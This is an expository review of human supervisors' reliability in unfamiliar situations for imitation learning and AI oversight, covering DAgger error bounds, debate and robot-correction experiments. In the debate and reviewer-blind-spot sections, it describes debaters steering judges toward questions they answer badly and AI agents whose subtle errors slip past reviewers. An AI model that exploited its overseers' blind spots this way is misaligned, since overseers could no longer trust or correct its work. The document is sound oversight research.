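# How reliable human overseers are in situations far from their experience

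## What correction schemes ask of a human supervisor

Some methods for training and overseeing AI systems let the system (the learner) act first and then ask a person (the supervisor, or overseer) what it should have done. These methods work only if the person answers well in whatever situation the learner has reached, and learners reach situations that people normally avoid. Machine learning research has mostly not established how reliable people are in those situations. Much of the evidence comes from psychology, records of professional judgement and accident investigations.

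*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes one such request, made to a drone pilot. The pilot first steered a 420-gram quadrotor through a forest while the researchers recorded the camera images and the pilot's commands, and they fitted a controller to the recording. The pilot avoided trees early, so the recording showed mostly straight flight with trees off to the side, and no hard turns. The controller copied the pilot imperfectly and sooner or later pointed the drone at a trunk, closer than the pilot had ever come, where only a hard turn would help. So the researchers let the controller fly the drone and asked the pilot to watch the camera picture and show the right command at each moment with a joystick. The joystick did not steer the drone, but the pilot's commands were added to the training data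 for the next version of the controller.

### Why a good imitation drifts

This kind of training is called imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A state is the learner's situation at a given moment, as far as it matters for the next action. For the drone, that is roughly where the trees are and how it is moving. The simplest version of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, treats the demonstrations as a table in which each row pairs a state with the action the demonstrator took. An ordinary learning algorithm then fits a policy to the rows, much as it would fit a spam filter to sorted email.

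Unlike a spam filter's errors, a drone's errors change what it receives as input next. If the drone turns slightly too little, it takes its next image from a slightly different place. This does no harm if the new place still resembles the demonstrations. Otherwise, the policy has fewer relevant examples to draw on and makes more errors, each of which carries the drone further from the situations demonstrated.

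*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly such errors can compound in the worst case. It also gives an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. The demonstrator, which in that experiment was a planning program rather than a person, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learner sometimes failed to jump in time and got stuck against the obstacle, because no demonstration showed how to get over it from that position. More demonstrations from the same program would have shown more early jumps.

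The same drift occurs outside robotics and games. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, describe it in language models that repair software over many steps, where one early mistake changes the model's input at every later step.

### The correction loop

The remedy in all three papers is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It runs as follows.

1. The supervisor demonstrates the task, and a learning algorithm fits a first policy to the recorded states and actions.
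2. The learner acts under its own policy. It reaches good states and bad ones, including those that only its own mistakes lead to.
3. The supervisor gives a label for every state the learner visited. A label is the supervisor's answer for one state, in this case the action the learner should have taken.
4. The new labels join the old data. Nothing is thrown away.
5. The algorithm fits a new policy to the whole collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

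After the last round, the designers keep the best policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also let the expert take control for part of the early rounds, because the first policies make mistakes that lead to many states that become irrelevant once the policy improves.

The DAgger loop fills the gap in the data but makes the supervisor's job harder. The supervisor has to deal with the consequences of incompetent behaviour, while a demonstrator deals only with states that competent behaviour leads to. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) points out that these consequences may call for manoeuvres that no normal demonstration contains. The robot in the study had to separate one object from a cluster on a table. Someone demonstrating the task pushes forward and from side to side, but someone correcting the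 robot after a series of botched pushes may need a more complicated move, and has to choose it without seeing what it would do.

Here, "interactive correction scheme" means DAgger or any related training method that collects labels on states the learner itself reaches. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, classify these schemes by who starts the interaction. The algorithm may request labels for every state, the robot may request help when some measure of novelty or risk gets too high, or the person may watch and step in. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, used the third approach for driving. The human expert takes control when the car looks unsafe, steers it back to safety and then returns control, and only the period under human control supplies labels. The expert no longer has to issue commands that the car ignores, but must now notice trouble as well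 as know how to correct it. Kelly and colleagues warn against using the method wherever people cannot do so quickly.

Robotics laboratories still work this way. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), the operator nudges the robot's hands through virtual-reality controllers while the policy supplies most of the motion. The kind of label operators give can also change during training. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a project with up to 96 robots, operators first take over and correct the robots' actions, and later only record whether each attempt succeeded.

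The same request turns up well outside robotics:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people compare answers written by the model in training, or a close relative of it, and mark the one they prefer.
- An AI agent that works on someone's computer may stop before a risky step, such as deleting files, and wait for the user to approve or refuse.
- A driverless car that cannot resolve a situation on the road may send a query to a remote human assistant.

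A wrong label given during training causes harm later, when the trained policy repeats the mistake in every similar state. An approval, or a reply to a car waiting for an answer, takes effect immediately, and there may be no time for a second opinion.

### Four meanings of "far from experience"

People who worry about oversight in unfamiliar situations can mean at least four different things, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the others.

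The state may be new to the learner, which is what machine-learning papers usually mean by novelty and the only kind their methods measure. Kelly and colleagues train several neural networks on the same data and use the spread of their outputs to measure the learner's "doubt", which should rise where data are thin. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) similarly trained several predictors of human preference and asked people about the pairs of video clips on which the predictors disagreed most. Neither measure depends on the person who answers. The tree trunk directly ahead was new to the drone's controller, but most people who have never flown anything could have pointed to the way round it. Cases like this account for much of DAgger's appeal.

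The state may also be new to the supervisor. From here on, "unfamiliar state" means a state unlike those in which the supervisor has practised. For example, a warehouse robot might have dropped a box into the same awkward gap every week for a year, and a supervisor on the first day of the job has to say how to get one out. The supervisor has no experience with the gap, although the learner has plenty of data on it. General knowledge of boxes and gaps may well be enough for the supervisor to manage. But nothing in the loop records that the supervisor is improvising, so the answer enters the data in the same form as a practised one.

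A supervisor can also lack the skill to label a state correctly, even a familiar one. A club player who has followed grandmaster chess for thirty years has seen thousands of positions like the one on the board and still cannot find the best move. The skill needed depends on the kind of label. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as controlling a non-human robot with many joints. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar argument about chatbots, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

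Judging a poem or a backflip is plausibly easier than producing one, but checking a long proof or a large change to a program can take nearly as much skill as writing it. The textbook also notes that the preferred answer need only be better than the alternative. A supervisor who compares two wrong answers can correctly pick the less wrong one, and the data won't show that both were wrong.

The last meaning is a low-feedback setting, in which the supervisor learns seldom, late or never whether an answer was right. A doctor who routinely judges moles harmless and never sees the patients again may learn very little from a thousand cases if nobody reports back on the errors. DAgger creates a mild version of this setting by design, because the drone ignores the pilot's joystick and the pilot can't see where a bad turn would have led. An operator who records whether a robot has finished packing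 a phone gets much better feedback, because the operator can look at the phone.

These conditions can occur together. The most important case for overseeing capable AI systems is an action that the supervisor has never seen before, cannot fully check and will get no later feedback on. The situation may be familiar to the learner throughout, in which case no measure of the learner's uncertainty would prompt anyone to take extra care.

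### Two kinds of error, and knowing which answers to trust

Designers of correction schemes often assume that a supervisor's errors are random and vary independently from answer to answer. Laskey and colleagues model each label as the supervisor's action plus noise that averages to zero. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the person answers a comparison at random. Averaging many answers removes errors of this sort. If nine people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of one another, their majority is right about 90% of the time, and a larger panel does better.

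Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, which recur on the same kind of question or are shared by many people. A pilot who always turns ten degrees too far will still average ten degrees too far over a thousand turns. Voting can even make these errors more common. If each of nine people has a 70% chance of preferring the longer of two answers when the longer one is wrong, the majority will prefer it about 90% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists a preference for length among the biases that models acquire from preference data, along with sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that flatter people or echo their beliefs.

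Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) accept computer-generated labels for a robot only where successive versions of its policy agree. They caution that agreement does not guarantee correctness, because the versions can share an error. People with the same training and blind spots can also agree on a wrong answer.

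In a DAgger loop, people don't usually label the same state repeatedly. Random labelling errors average out when the learning algorithm fits one policy to many neighbouring states. A rare kind of state has few labelled neighbours, so even random errors persist there. The effect of unfamiliarity on the supervisor matters more. If it only makes answers noisier, more labels would correct the problem, but if it biases most people's answers in the same direction, more labels will reinforce the mistake.

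A supervisor who often errs can still be useful if they report low confidence when they are likely to be wrong. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration doesn't require accuracy, since someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions and reports 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but not useful as a supervisor.

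A scheme needs well-calibrated supervisors to sort good labels from bad ones or to send hard cases to someone else. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, and left those pairs out of the data. This option protects the learner only if people notice when they can't judge reliably. People who are well calibrated on everyday cases may not notice this in unfamiliar ones.

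### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical results about correction schemes show what follows if the labels have certain properties, but they cannot show that people supply such labels. Experiments in which people correct robots can partly show whether they do, because researchers can compare each label with a known good action or test the resulting policy. However, people find most of the tasks easy, so these experiments mainly show how well people label when they are asked in an awkward way or when the state is new to the learner.

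The cleanest evidence about states that are new to the supervisor comes from experiments that give experts in chess, medicine or some other field an altered problem. The experimenter knows the right answer and controls how far the problem departs from normal practice, but the sessions are short and little is at stake. Long-run records of expert judgement cover real work over many years, including work with little feedback, but nobody controlled which questions came up or how hard they were.

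Accident reports describe how people respond to real surprise and pressure when an automated system hands them a problem. The reports can show how a competent person comes to fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because investigators mostly study the cases that went wrong and few people write up the handovers that went well.

The most relevant trials are those in which people check the output of AI systems and those that test methods for helping people judge work they could not judge unaided. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a supervisor's verdict, so both kinds of trial use tasks on which someone already knows it. This limits what the trials can show, because nobody may know the right answer in the hardest cases of real oversight.

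## What the mathematical guarantees assume about the supervisor's answers

DAgger comes with a proof that its learner can end up nearly as good as the supervisor, under conditions where a learner trained only on demonstrations may do far worse. The proof treats the supervisor as a rule that gives an answer in every state. It does not require the answers to be right, but the guarantee is less useful when they are wrong.

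### The bounds for plain imitation and for DAgger

Ross and colleagues measure a policy by its total cost over a task. Their notation is short:

- T is the number of steps in the task.
- π is the learner's policy. π* ("pi star") is the supervisor's, and gives the supervisor's answer in every state, including states the supervisor would never reach alone.
- J(π) is the expected total cost when π acts for all T steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so J is never more than T.
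- ε is the probability, on an average step, that the learner's action differs from the supervisor's.

For plain imitation, ε refers to the states that the supervisor visits, and the bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because it covers the worst case, in which a learner that slips once never recovers. The learner has T chances to slip and can lose up to T steps each time. With T = 100 and ε = 1%, the extra loss can be as high as 100, which is every step of the task, so the bound guarantees nothing. But an exact calculation for a learner that slips with 1% probability per step and never recovers gives about 37 wrong steps in 100. That is still a lot for a learner that copies 99% of the supervisor's actions correctly, and Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

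For DAgger, ε refers to the states that the learner itself visits, and the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The new symbol, u, is the most that a single deviation can add to the total cost if the supervisor acts from then on. The proof compares a series of hybrids. In one, the learner acts for the first 40 steps and the supervisor for the remaining 60. In the next, the learner acts for 41 and the supervisor for 59. These two differ only in who acts at step 41, so their total costs differ only if the learner disagrees with the supervisor there, and then by at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such changes. The learner disagrees with probability ε on average, so together the changes add at most uTε to the total cost.

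In the full theorem, ε is the error of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, on all the states visited during training. The number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the bound includes a small extra term that does not depend on T. The training procedure must also be "no-regret", which means that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best fixed policy. Gao and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on the error a learner can achieve on the states it visits.

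### Where the supervisor's competence enters

With T = 100 and ε = 1%, a supervisor who can undo any deviation in one step gives u = 1 and an extra cost of at most 1. If recovery takes five steps, the limit is 5. If the supervisor cannot recover at all, u approaches 100 and so does the limit, which matches the limit for plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) call their version of u the recoverability parameter and confirm that in the worst case it removes DAgger's advantage.

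A supervisor can combine an excellent J(π*) with a terrible u. Suppose a car begins to slide on ice. A driver with many winters of practice straightens it in a couple of seconds, so u is small. Another driver, just as good on dry roads, has never driven on ice, turns the wheel the wrong way and ends up in a ditch. That driver's u is close to T, but J(π*) may still be excellent, because it is the cost when the supervisor drives from the start, and a careful driver may never skid. An ordinary driving record would therefore not reveal the high u.

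The inequality still holds for the second driver. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can follow any policy, even a suboptimal one. A bad supervisor makes the right-hand side larger, and a designer who does not know u cannot tell how large it is.

A high u can be due to the task rather than the supervisor. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) mentions "cliff-like" problems, in which no policy can recover after a single mistake. A better supervisor would not help with these problems, though one would help a great deal on ice, and u alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

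ε can mislead in a different way, because it measures disagreement with the labels and takes no account of whether they are right. An erratic supervisor is hard to copy, so ε stays high and the designers can see that something is wrong. A supervisor who brakes hard on every patch of ice is very easy to copy. ε can fall almost to zero while the learner picks up a dangerous habit.

More recent theory has changed the case for DAgger, but DAgger still depends on the supervisor. Foster and colleagues show that a learner using demonstrations alone can keep its total error growing in proportion to T instead of T², if it uses a particular loss function and can represent the supervisor's policy exactly. This version of the result covers supervisors who always give the same action in the same state. Under those conditions, asking the supervisor about the learner's own states brings no general improvement.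 Wherever this applied, designers could keep the supervisor in familiar situations.

It probably doesn't apply everywhere, since learners are often too small to copy the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues themselves think interaction likely does help in practice, through mechanisms that current theory is too coarse to capture. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) identify one such mechanism in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* A learner that can ask the expert about the states it reaches only needs to represent how good each action is when the expert acts afterwards, which can be much simpler than the expert's exact policy. They prove that demonstrations alone cannot in general achieve this. In their tests, the gains were largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The expert was also a neural network, so the tests don't show what would happen with a human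 expert.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the learner departs from its labels on 1% of them. Labels are always right on familiar states but wrong on 20% of unfamiliar ones. A step can go wrong because the learner ignored the label or because the label was bad, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

T × (departure rate + share of visits to unfamiliar states × label error rate).

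If unfamiliar states make up 2% of visits, the bound is 100 × (0.01 + 0.02 × 0.20) = 1.4 wrong steps. If they make up 50%, it is 100 × (0.01 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 11. The supervisor is equally reliable in both cases, and the only difference is where the learner goes. Better imitation would hardly help in the second case, because a learner that copied every label perfectly would still have a bound of 10. These figures leave out the consequences of wrong steps. If each wrong step added up to three steps' worth of cost, even with a perfect policy taking over afterwards, the bound on the extra cost in the second case would be 33.

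Suppose the designers ask 11 people about each unfamiliar state and use the majority answer. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 1.2% of the time when their mistakes are independent and 20% of the time when they all make the same ones. A mixture of shared and independent mistakes is more realistic. If everyone gets the same 10% of unfamiliar states wrong, and independent mistakes on the rest bring each person's total error rate to 20%, the majority is wrong just over 10% of the time. Even a panel of a thousand would be wrong at least 10% of the time.

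| Labels on unfamiliar states | Error rate of the majority | Bound, 2% of visits unfamiliar | Bound, 50% of visits unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 people, independent errors | 1.2% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 11 people, half of each person's errors shared | 10% | 1.2 | 6 |
| 11 people, all errors shared (same as one person) | 20% | 1.4 | 11 |

Statistics can help find some systematic errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reviews models, dating back to Dawid and Skene's work in 1979, that separate a labeller's bias from random slips by estimating the true labels and each person's reliability together. Later models also estimate how hard each item is. But all of these models rely on comparing people's answers. They can detect the bias if one labeller out of 11 always brakes on ice, but if all 11 do, braking appears correct and the icy states appear easy because everybody agrees about them.

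### Guarantees for learners that ask for help

A separate line of theory deals with irreversible mistakes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell in advance which is which. The learner risks permanent low reward by experimenting, but may miss the high reward if it never does.

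In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that explores enough to be sure of eventually acting optimally in any computable environment. They prove that such an agent is certain to end up either destroyed or "incapacitated" unless some course of action earns nearly perfect rewards forever. By "incapacitated" they mean so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

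In both papers, the learner can ask a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program, what to do. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Cohen and Hutter (2020), the agent considers many possible models of the world and keeps the most probable ones, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It picks the plan with the best worst-case result among those models, and defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better. In the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability as close to 1 as the designers like, the agent will never be the first to cause a given kind of event.

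The theorem does, however, allow the mentor to cause the event for the first time while acting on the agent's behalf. Cohen and Hutter assume only that the mentor's policy is on the agent's list of candidate policies, which may be infinite and can include bad ones.

They also warn that when a person watches and steps in, that mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one the mentor would never have carried out. Being good at a job is therefore weak evidence that a person can stop someone else from doing it badly. For example, a system administrator would not type forty commands that together wipe the backups, but might well approve them one at a time.

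To become self-sufficient, a learner has to reuse old answers in new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make this possible with an assumption they call local generalization. Let x be the current situation and x′ an earlier one, let m(x) be the mentor's action in x, and let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step after taking action a in x. The assumption is that, for some fixed number L,

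|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

In words, the mentor's advice for a similar situation is almost as safe as the mentor's advice for this one. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, using the advice for the similar situation changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that under local generalization alone, a learner that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. Their positive result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known family simple enough to learn. With both conditions, the gap between mentor and learner and the rate of asking shrink to zero over time. The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards in general.

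These assumptions do constrain the mentor a little. Local generalization rules out some sudden lapses. For example, the mentor can't give a right answer in one situation and a disastrous one in a nearly identical situation where the first answer would also have worked. But the mentor's answers can still get steadily worse as situations become less familiar. The mentor also has a fixed policy, so its answers don't change over time through fatigue or persuasion.

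All the guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with 99.9% probability on each step gets through 1,000 steps safely only about 37% of the time, and so does a learner that exactly matches the mentor. The 2024 paper scores the mentor on the inputs the learner meets, so the standard drops if the mentor handles those inputs badly. The 2025 paper sets a stricter test, in which the mentor starts from the same state as the learner but then takes its own actions.

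Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) in which the learner can do better than a mediocre mentor. The result requires the mentor to take only safe actions and to have some chance of taking the best one, so it assumes the mentor is competent at avoiding unsafe actions, which is in doubt.

The guarantees also take effect slowly. If situations can differ in n ways, the 2025 paper's bound on the average shortfall after T steps shrinks roughly as T to the power −1/(2n + 2). With n = 10, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

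### Assuming that people are seldom wrong

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) starts from an explicit assumption about how often people err. The UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving works, studies a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue about a hard question and break it down until a person has to answer only small questions. Systematic mistakes in those small answers can decide the debate.

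The assumption is that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. (This ε is a human error rate and is unrelated to the imitation error in DAgger's bound.)

The guarantee then depends on whether the supervisor's error rate is measured on the natural distribution, meaning the mix of questions people normally receive, or on the mix that trained debaters put to the judge. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of natural questions. Because training rewards debaters for winning, a debater might learn to steer towards that 1%. If half of the judge's questions came from it, at least half of the judge's answers would be wrong, even though the error rate on natural questions would still be 1%. Designers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural mix, and people's reliability on that mix may be a poor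 guide to their reliability on the debaters' questions.

Irving's proposal lets one debater override a limited share of the human answers. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a test that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, he can replace the person's answer with any other. With ideal debaters, Alice wins only if her argument would still hold whichever ε-fraction of the human answers were wrong.

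Bob's test would be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, just after the debaters receive the question. During the debate, the designers use Cliff to decide whether to reject each human answer, and restore the frozen copy after every decision. They also test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. Irving concedes that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. He also concedes that the guarantee is less clear for debaters with limited computing power.

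Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, asked how anyone could choose ε, since measuring an error rate requires true answers and nobody has them for many of the questions people would have to judge. Irving replied that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers to compare with, which gives some idea of ε if the distribution is known. Otherwise, he suggested, the designers can raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.

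Neither answer solves the problem. The comparison reveals errors that more effort would fix, but not errors that the expert team also makes. Tuning ε by usefulness provides as much protection as the project can tolerate, which may be less than it needs, and Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing".

Wei Dai also suspected that Bob might have too much power on narrow questions. Suppose the distribution covers a million questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can cancel 10,000 answers. An argument about one new reactor design might depend on only 50 of them. Bob could cancel all 50, and Alice would lose even if she were right. Such a protocol could be safe against systematic error but of little use for specialised work, which is a large part of what people want capable systems for.

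### Whether human values hold up in strange situations

Irving's assumption concerns answers that are right or wrong. Wei Dai has raised the broader worry that people's values might also fail outside the conditions that shaped them. Machine-learning models often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data, and a skilled adversary can construct inputs that fool them. Human judgements of what is good also came from limited experience, and nobody designed them to work everywhere. Perhaps they make sense only in a small range of situations and become close to random outside it.

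If so, even an AI system that tries to help could do damage. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral thinking could not keep up, or offer them options as hard to resist as an addictive game. While looking for what people most want, it might in effect search for the inputs on which their judgement fails. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments. A supervisor's sincere approval would then be poor evidence that an outcome was good.

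Several researchers disagreed with parts of this:

- People can reason explicitly and notice when they are confused, which gives them a defence that image classifiers lack. Human reasoning has also coped well with environments far from those in which it evolved, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Wei Dai's answer was that intuition and reasoning often err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, and that cults and conspiracy theories already exploit this without any help from AI.
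- Values may have no external standard to fail against. If someone sincerely prefers one strange outcome to another, it is hard to see what would make the preference mistaken. Wei Dai thought it wrong to treat an essentially random reaction as a person's real values, but offered no formal account of the difference.
- A system could defer to people under better conditions, with time to think and nobody manipulating them, instead of to whoever happens to be in charge. This changes whose answers count, but somebody still has to decide what "better conditions" are.

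A related exchange about debate produced a more practical suggestion. An overseer might know where human judgement has proved reliable without knowing the right answer elsewhere, just as physicists began to see where Newton's theory broke down before they had a replacement. A system could then report that a question lies outside the tested range and decline to answer. This would make the system less capable, because it would have to hold back on some questions that it could answer correctly. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could draw the boundary for philosophical and moral questions, where proposals that looked sound at first have often turned out to be flawed.

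The analogy with machine learning is suggestive, but we can't tell from it how far from ordinary life human values stop working, or whether they fail suddenly or gradually. The reply about explicit reasoning seems strong for situations that are merely new, which people often adapt to. It is much weaker when something is actively searching for arguments that will persuade them.

### Mistakes that reviewers tend to miss

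A search of that kind can happen without bad intentions. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of AI safety research and people check the results. Even assuming that the agents are not secretly working against anyone, the paper predicts serious undetected errors, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

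Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 45 obvious mistakes and 5 subtle ones, or 50% of the total. If training then eliminates that many of each kind, 5 obvious mistakes and 45 subtle ones remain. Reviewers who are just as careful as before now catch only 9 of these 50, or 18%. The agent makes half as many mistakes, but anyone who still assumes a 50% catch rate will be far too confident in work that passes review.

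Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why AI mistakes may be hard to spot. Some may be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. Agents built from the same model may share errors, so ten reassuring papers can provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. Agents can also write more than people have time to read carefully, and human reviewers may be unable to evaluate some future arguments at all.

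The paper considers several possible answers. One is that science has always contained bad judgement and has corrected it over time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiment and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues accept this answer for fields where people can test ideas easily and survive being wrong. But someone who wrongly certifies a powerful AI system as safe may learn of the error only after the system is released.

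Another option is to improve the reviewers through better selection, training, software and structured discussion, which Bowkis and colleagues think would help but probably not enough. Designers could also train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but confirming this requires someone who can judge the harder task. They could instead break a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of the pieces are still hard to judge, and nobody has a good method for recombining uncertain answers whose errors are related.

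The direction of the effect is hard to dispute wherever approval is the training signal and reviewers have blind spots, but the paper includes little measurement of its size. Training might remove so many mistakes that the rest do little harm, or it might leave a few fatal ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this on problems with known answers. Researchers could give non-experts tasks that a specialist can mark, or use research questions whose answers appeared only after the AI system's training data ended. They could also have one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and count how many a second team finds with AI help.

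## Experiments with people correcting robots

The mathematical guarantees take the supervisor's answers as given, but experiments with robots can put them to the test.

### Ten students and a robot arm

Laskey and colleagues compared demonstrating with labelling on their task of separating one object from a cluster. The robot arm could only rotate at its base and extend. It had to push four blocks until the centre of at least one was 10 cm or more from the centres of the others. Ten students at the University of California, Berkeley, taught it. They knew robotics but not the training methods, and they practised both ways of teaching beforehand.

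Each student first drove the arm through the task 20 times with a game controller. To train one policy, the student then drove it 40 more times. The other policy replaced this extra driving with DAgger, a method meant to fix the weaknesses of plain demonstration. The arm made 40 attempts under its own policy, in two batches, and the student watched each attempt afterwards on video at half speed, using a mouse to show how the arm should have moved. On new arrangements of the blocks, the policies trained only by driving succeeded about 60% of the time and those trained with DAgger about 40%, with the same number of trajectories.

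One possible reason is that the corrections, such as backing up or changing direction sharply, were harder to learn than ordinary pushes. On trajectories held back from training, the partly labelled policies differed from the student's answer by 3.4 mm on average, compared with 2.1 mm for the others. But careless labels would also raise this error, since no network can predict noise, so we can't tell which problem caused it.

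In a follow-up check of the human labels, five of the students drove five more demonstrations and then labelled recordings of their own driving, trying to match what they had done. The correlation between the labels and the driving was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. For translation, the labels accounted for about 5% of the variation in how the same person had moved the arm in and out.

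The check used states that the students had reached themselves, in a task each of them had by then driven more than sixty times, so the low correlations aren't evidence that people fail in unfamiliar states. This time, the arm didn't respond to them, and they used a mouse and a slowed-down video instead of a game controller. The correlations show how much worse people can do without feedback from the machine. Labels in strange states might be worse still, but this check didn't test them.

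### When correct labels still mislead the learner

The same paper includes simulations with a perfect supervisor, a program that knew the best move in every square of 100 randomly generated grids. When the learner could represent only simple rules, it did better if the supervisor labelled the states the learner reached than if the supervisor gave demonstrations. When the learner was flexible enough to copy the supervisor, the two methods did equally well. Laskey and colleagues then repeated the test with the flexible learner, replacing each of the supervisor's labels with a random action with 30% probability. Both methods needed more data but still reached the supervisor's level of performance.

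That is encouraging only if human errors resemble random replacements. The simulated supervisor made no systematic errors, and it was no more likely to make a mistake in an unfamiliar part of the grid than on the usual route.

Labelling can also fail when every label is correct. Suppose a robot chooses left or right three times in a row, and its policy is so simple that it must make the same choice every time. If it first chooses right, it enters the right-hand branch. If it first chooses left, it enters the left-hand branch three times out of four, but slips onto the right-hand branch the rest of the time. The supervisor's labels are as follows.

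| Where the robot ends up | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand branch | Left | Left | Left |
| Right-hand branch | Left | Right | Right |

Always going left is the better policy. It differs from the supervisor's choices twice after each slip, or 0.5 times per run on average, while always going right differs once on every run. This becomes clear with enough demonstrations, because they contain an average of 2.5 lefts and 0.5 rights each.

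But if slips happen to dominate the first few demonstrations, the learner starts by always going right. It then visits only the right-hand branch, and every run adds one "left" label and two "right" labels to the data. The "right" labels stay in the majority however many labels the supervisor supplies, so the policy never changes.

Laskey and colleagues prove that the probability of this failure is at least ce^(−m), where m is the number of initial demonstrations and c is a positive constant. In this example it is 25% after one demonstration and about four in ten million after 20, so a designer could avoid this particular trap by collecting a few more demonstrations. The result doesn't contradict the DAgger bound, which concerns the learner's error on the states it visits. On the right-hand branch, always going right is the best such a simple learner can do.

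They also built a less artificial case, in which a simulated object becomes four times heavier in one part of the workspace. Demonstrations never entered that part, but the learner's own runs did, and the learner then tried to fit a single linear rule to two regions that needed different ones. As before, learning from demonstrations worked and learning from labels failed, even though the labels were correct.

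When a robot learns poorly from labels for states it reached itself, the cause may be the learner rather than the person who supplied the labels. This is less likely in the student experiment, where the learner was a deep neural network, but still possible.

### Giving the person the controls

A fairly direct remedy for missing feedback is to let the person drive. Kelly and colleagues designed the takeover method, HG-DAgger, because people control a vehicle partly by sensing how it responds. Under the original DAgger, control may switch randomly between person and car from moment to moment, which a driver feels as steering lag. Pilots who sense that they have lost some control of an aircraft tend to overcorrect, and Kelly and colleagues expected drivers' labels to become less accurate in a similar way.

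Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres. All the policies started from 10,000 labels from an expert driving normally, and the interactive methods then went through five rounds of up to 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the alternatives. Ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner took control more of the time. They suspect that the apparent lag had begun to spoil the labels, but they did not measure the labels' quality.

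Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The policy trained on demonstrations alone left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. These counts are very small, and the researchers treat them only as a reason to test further.

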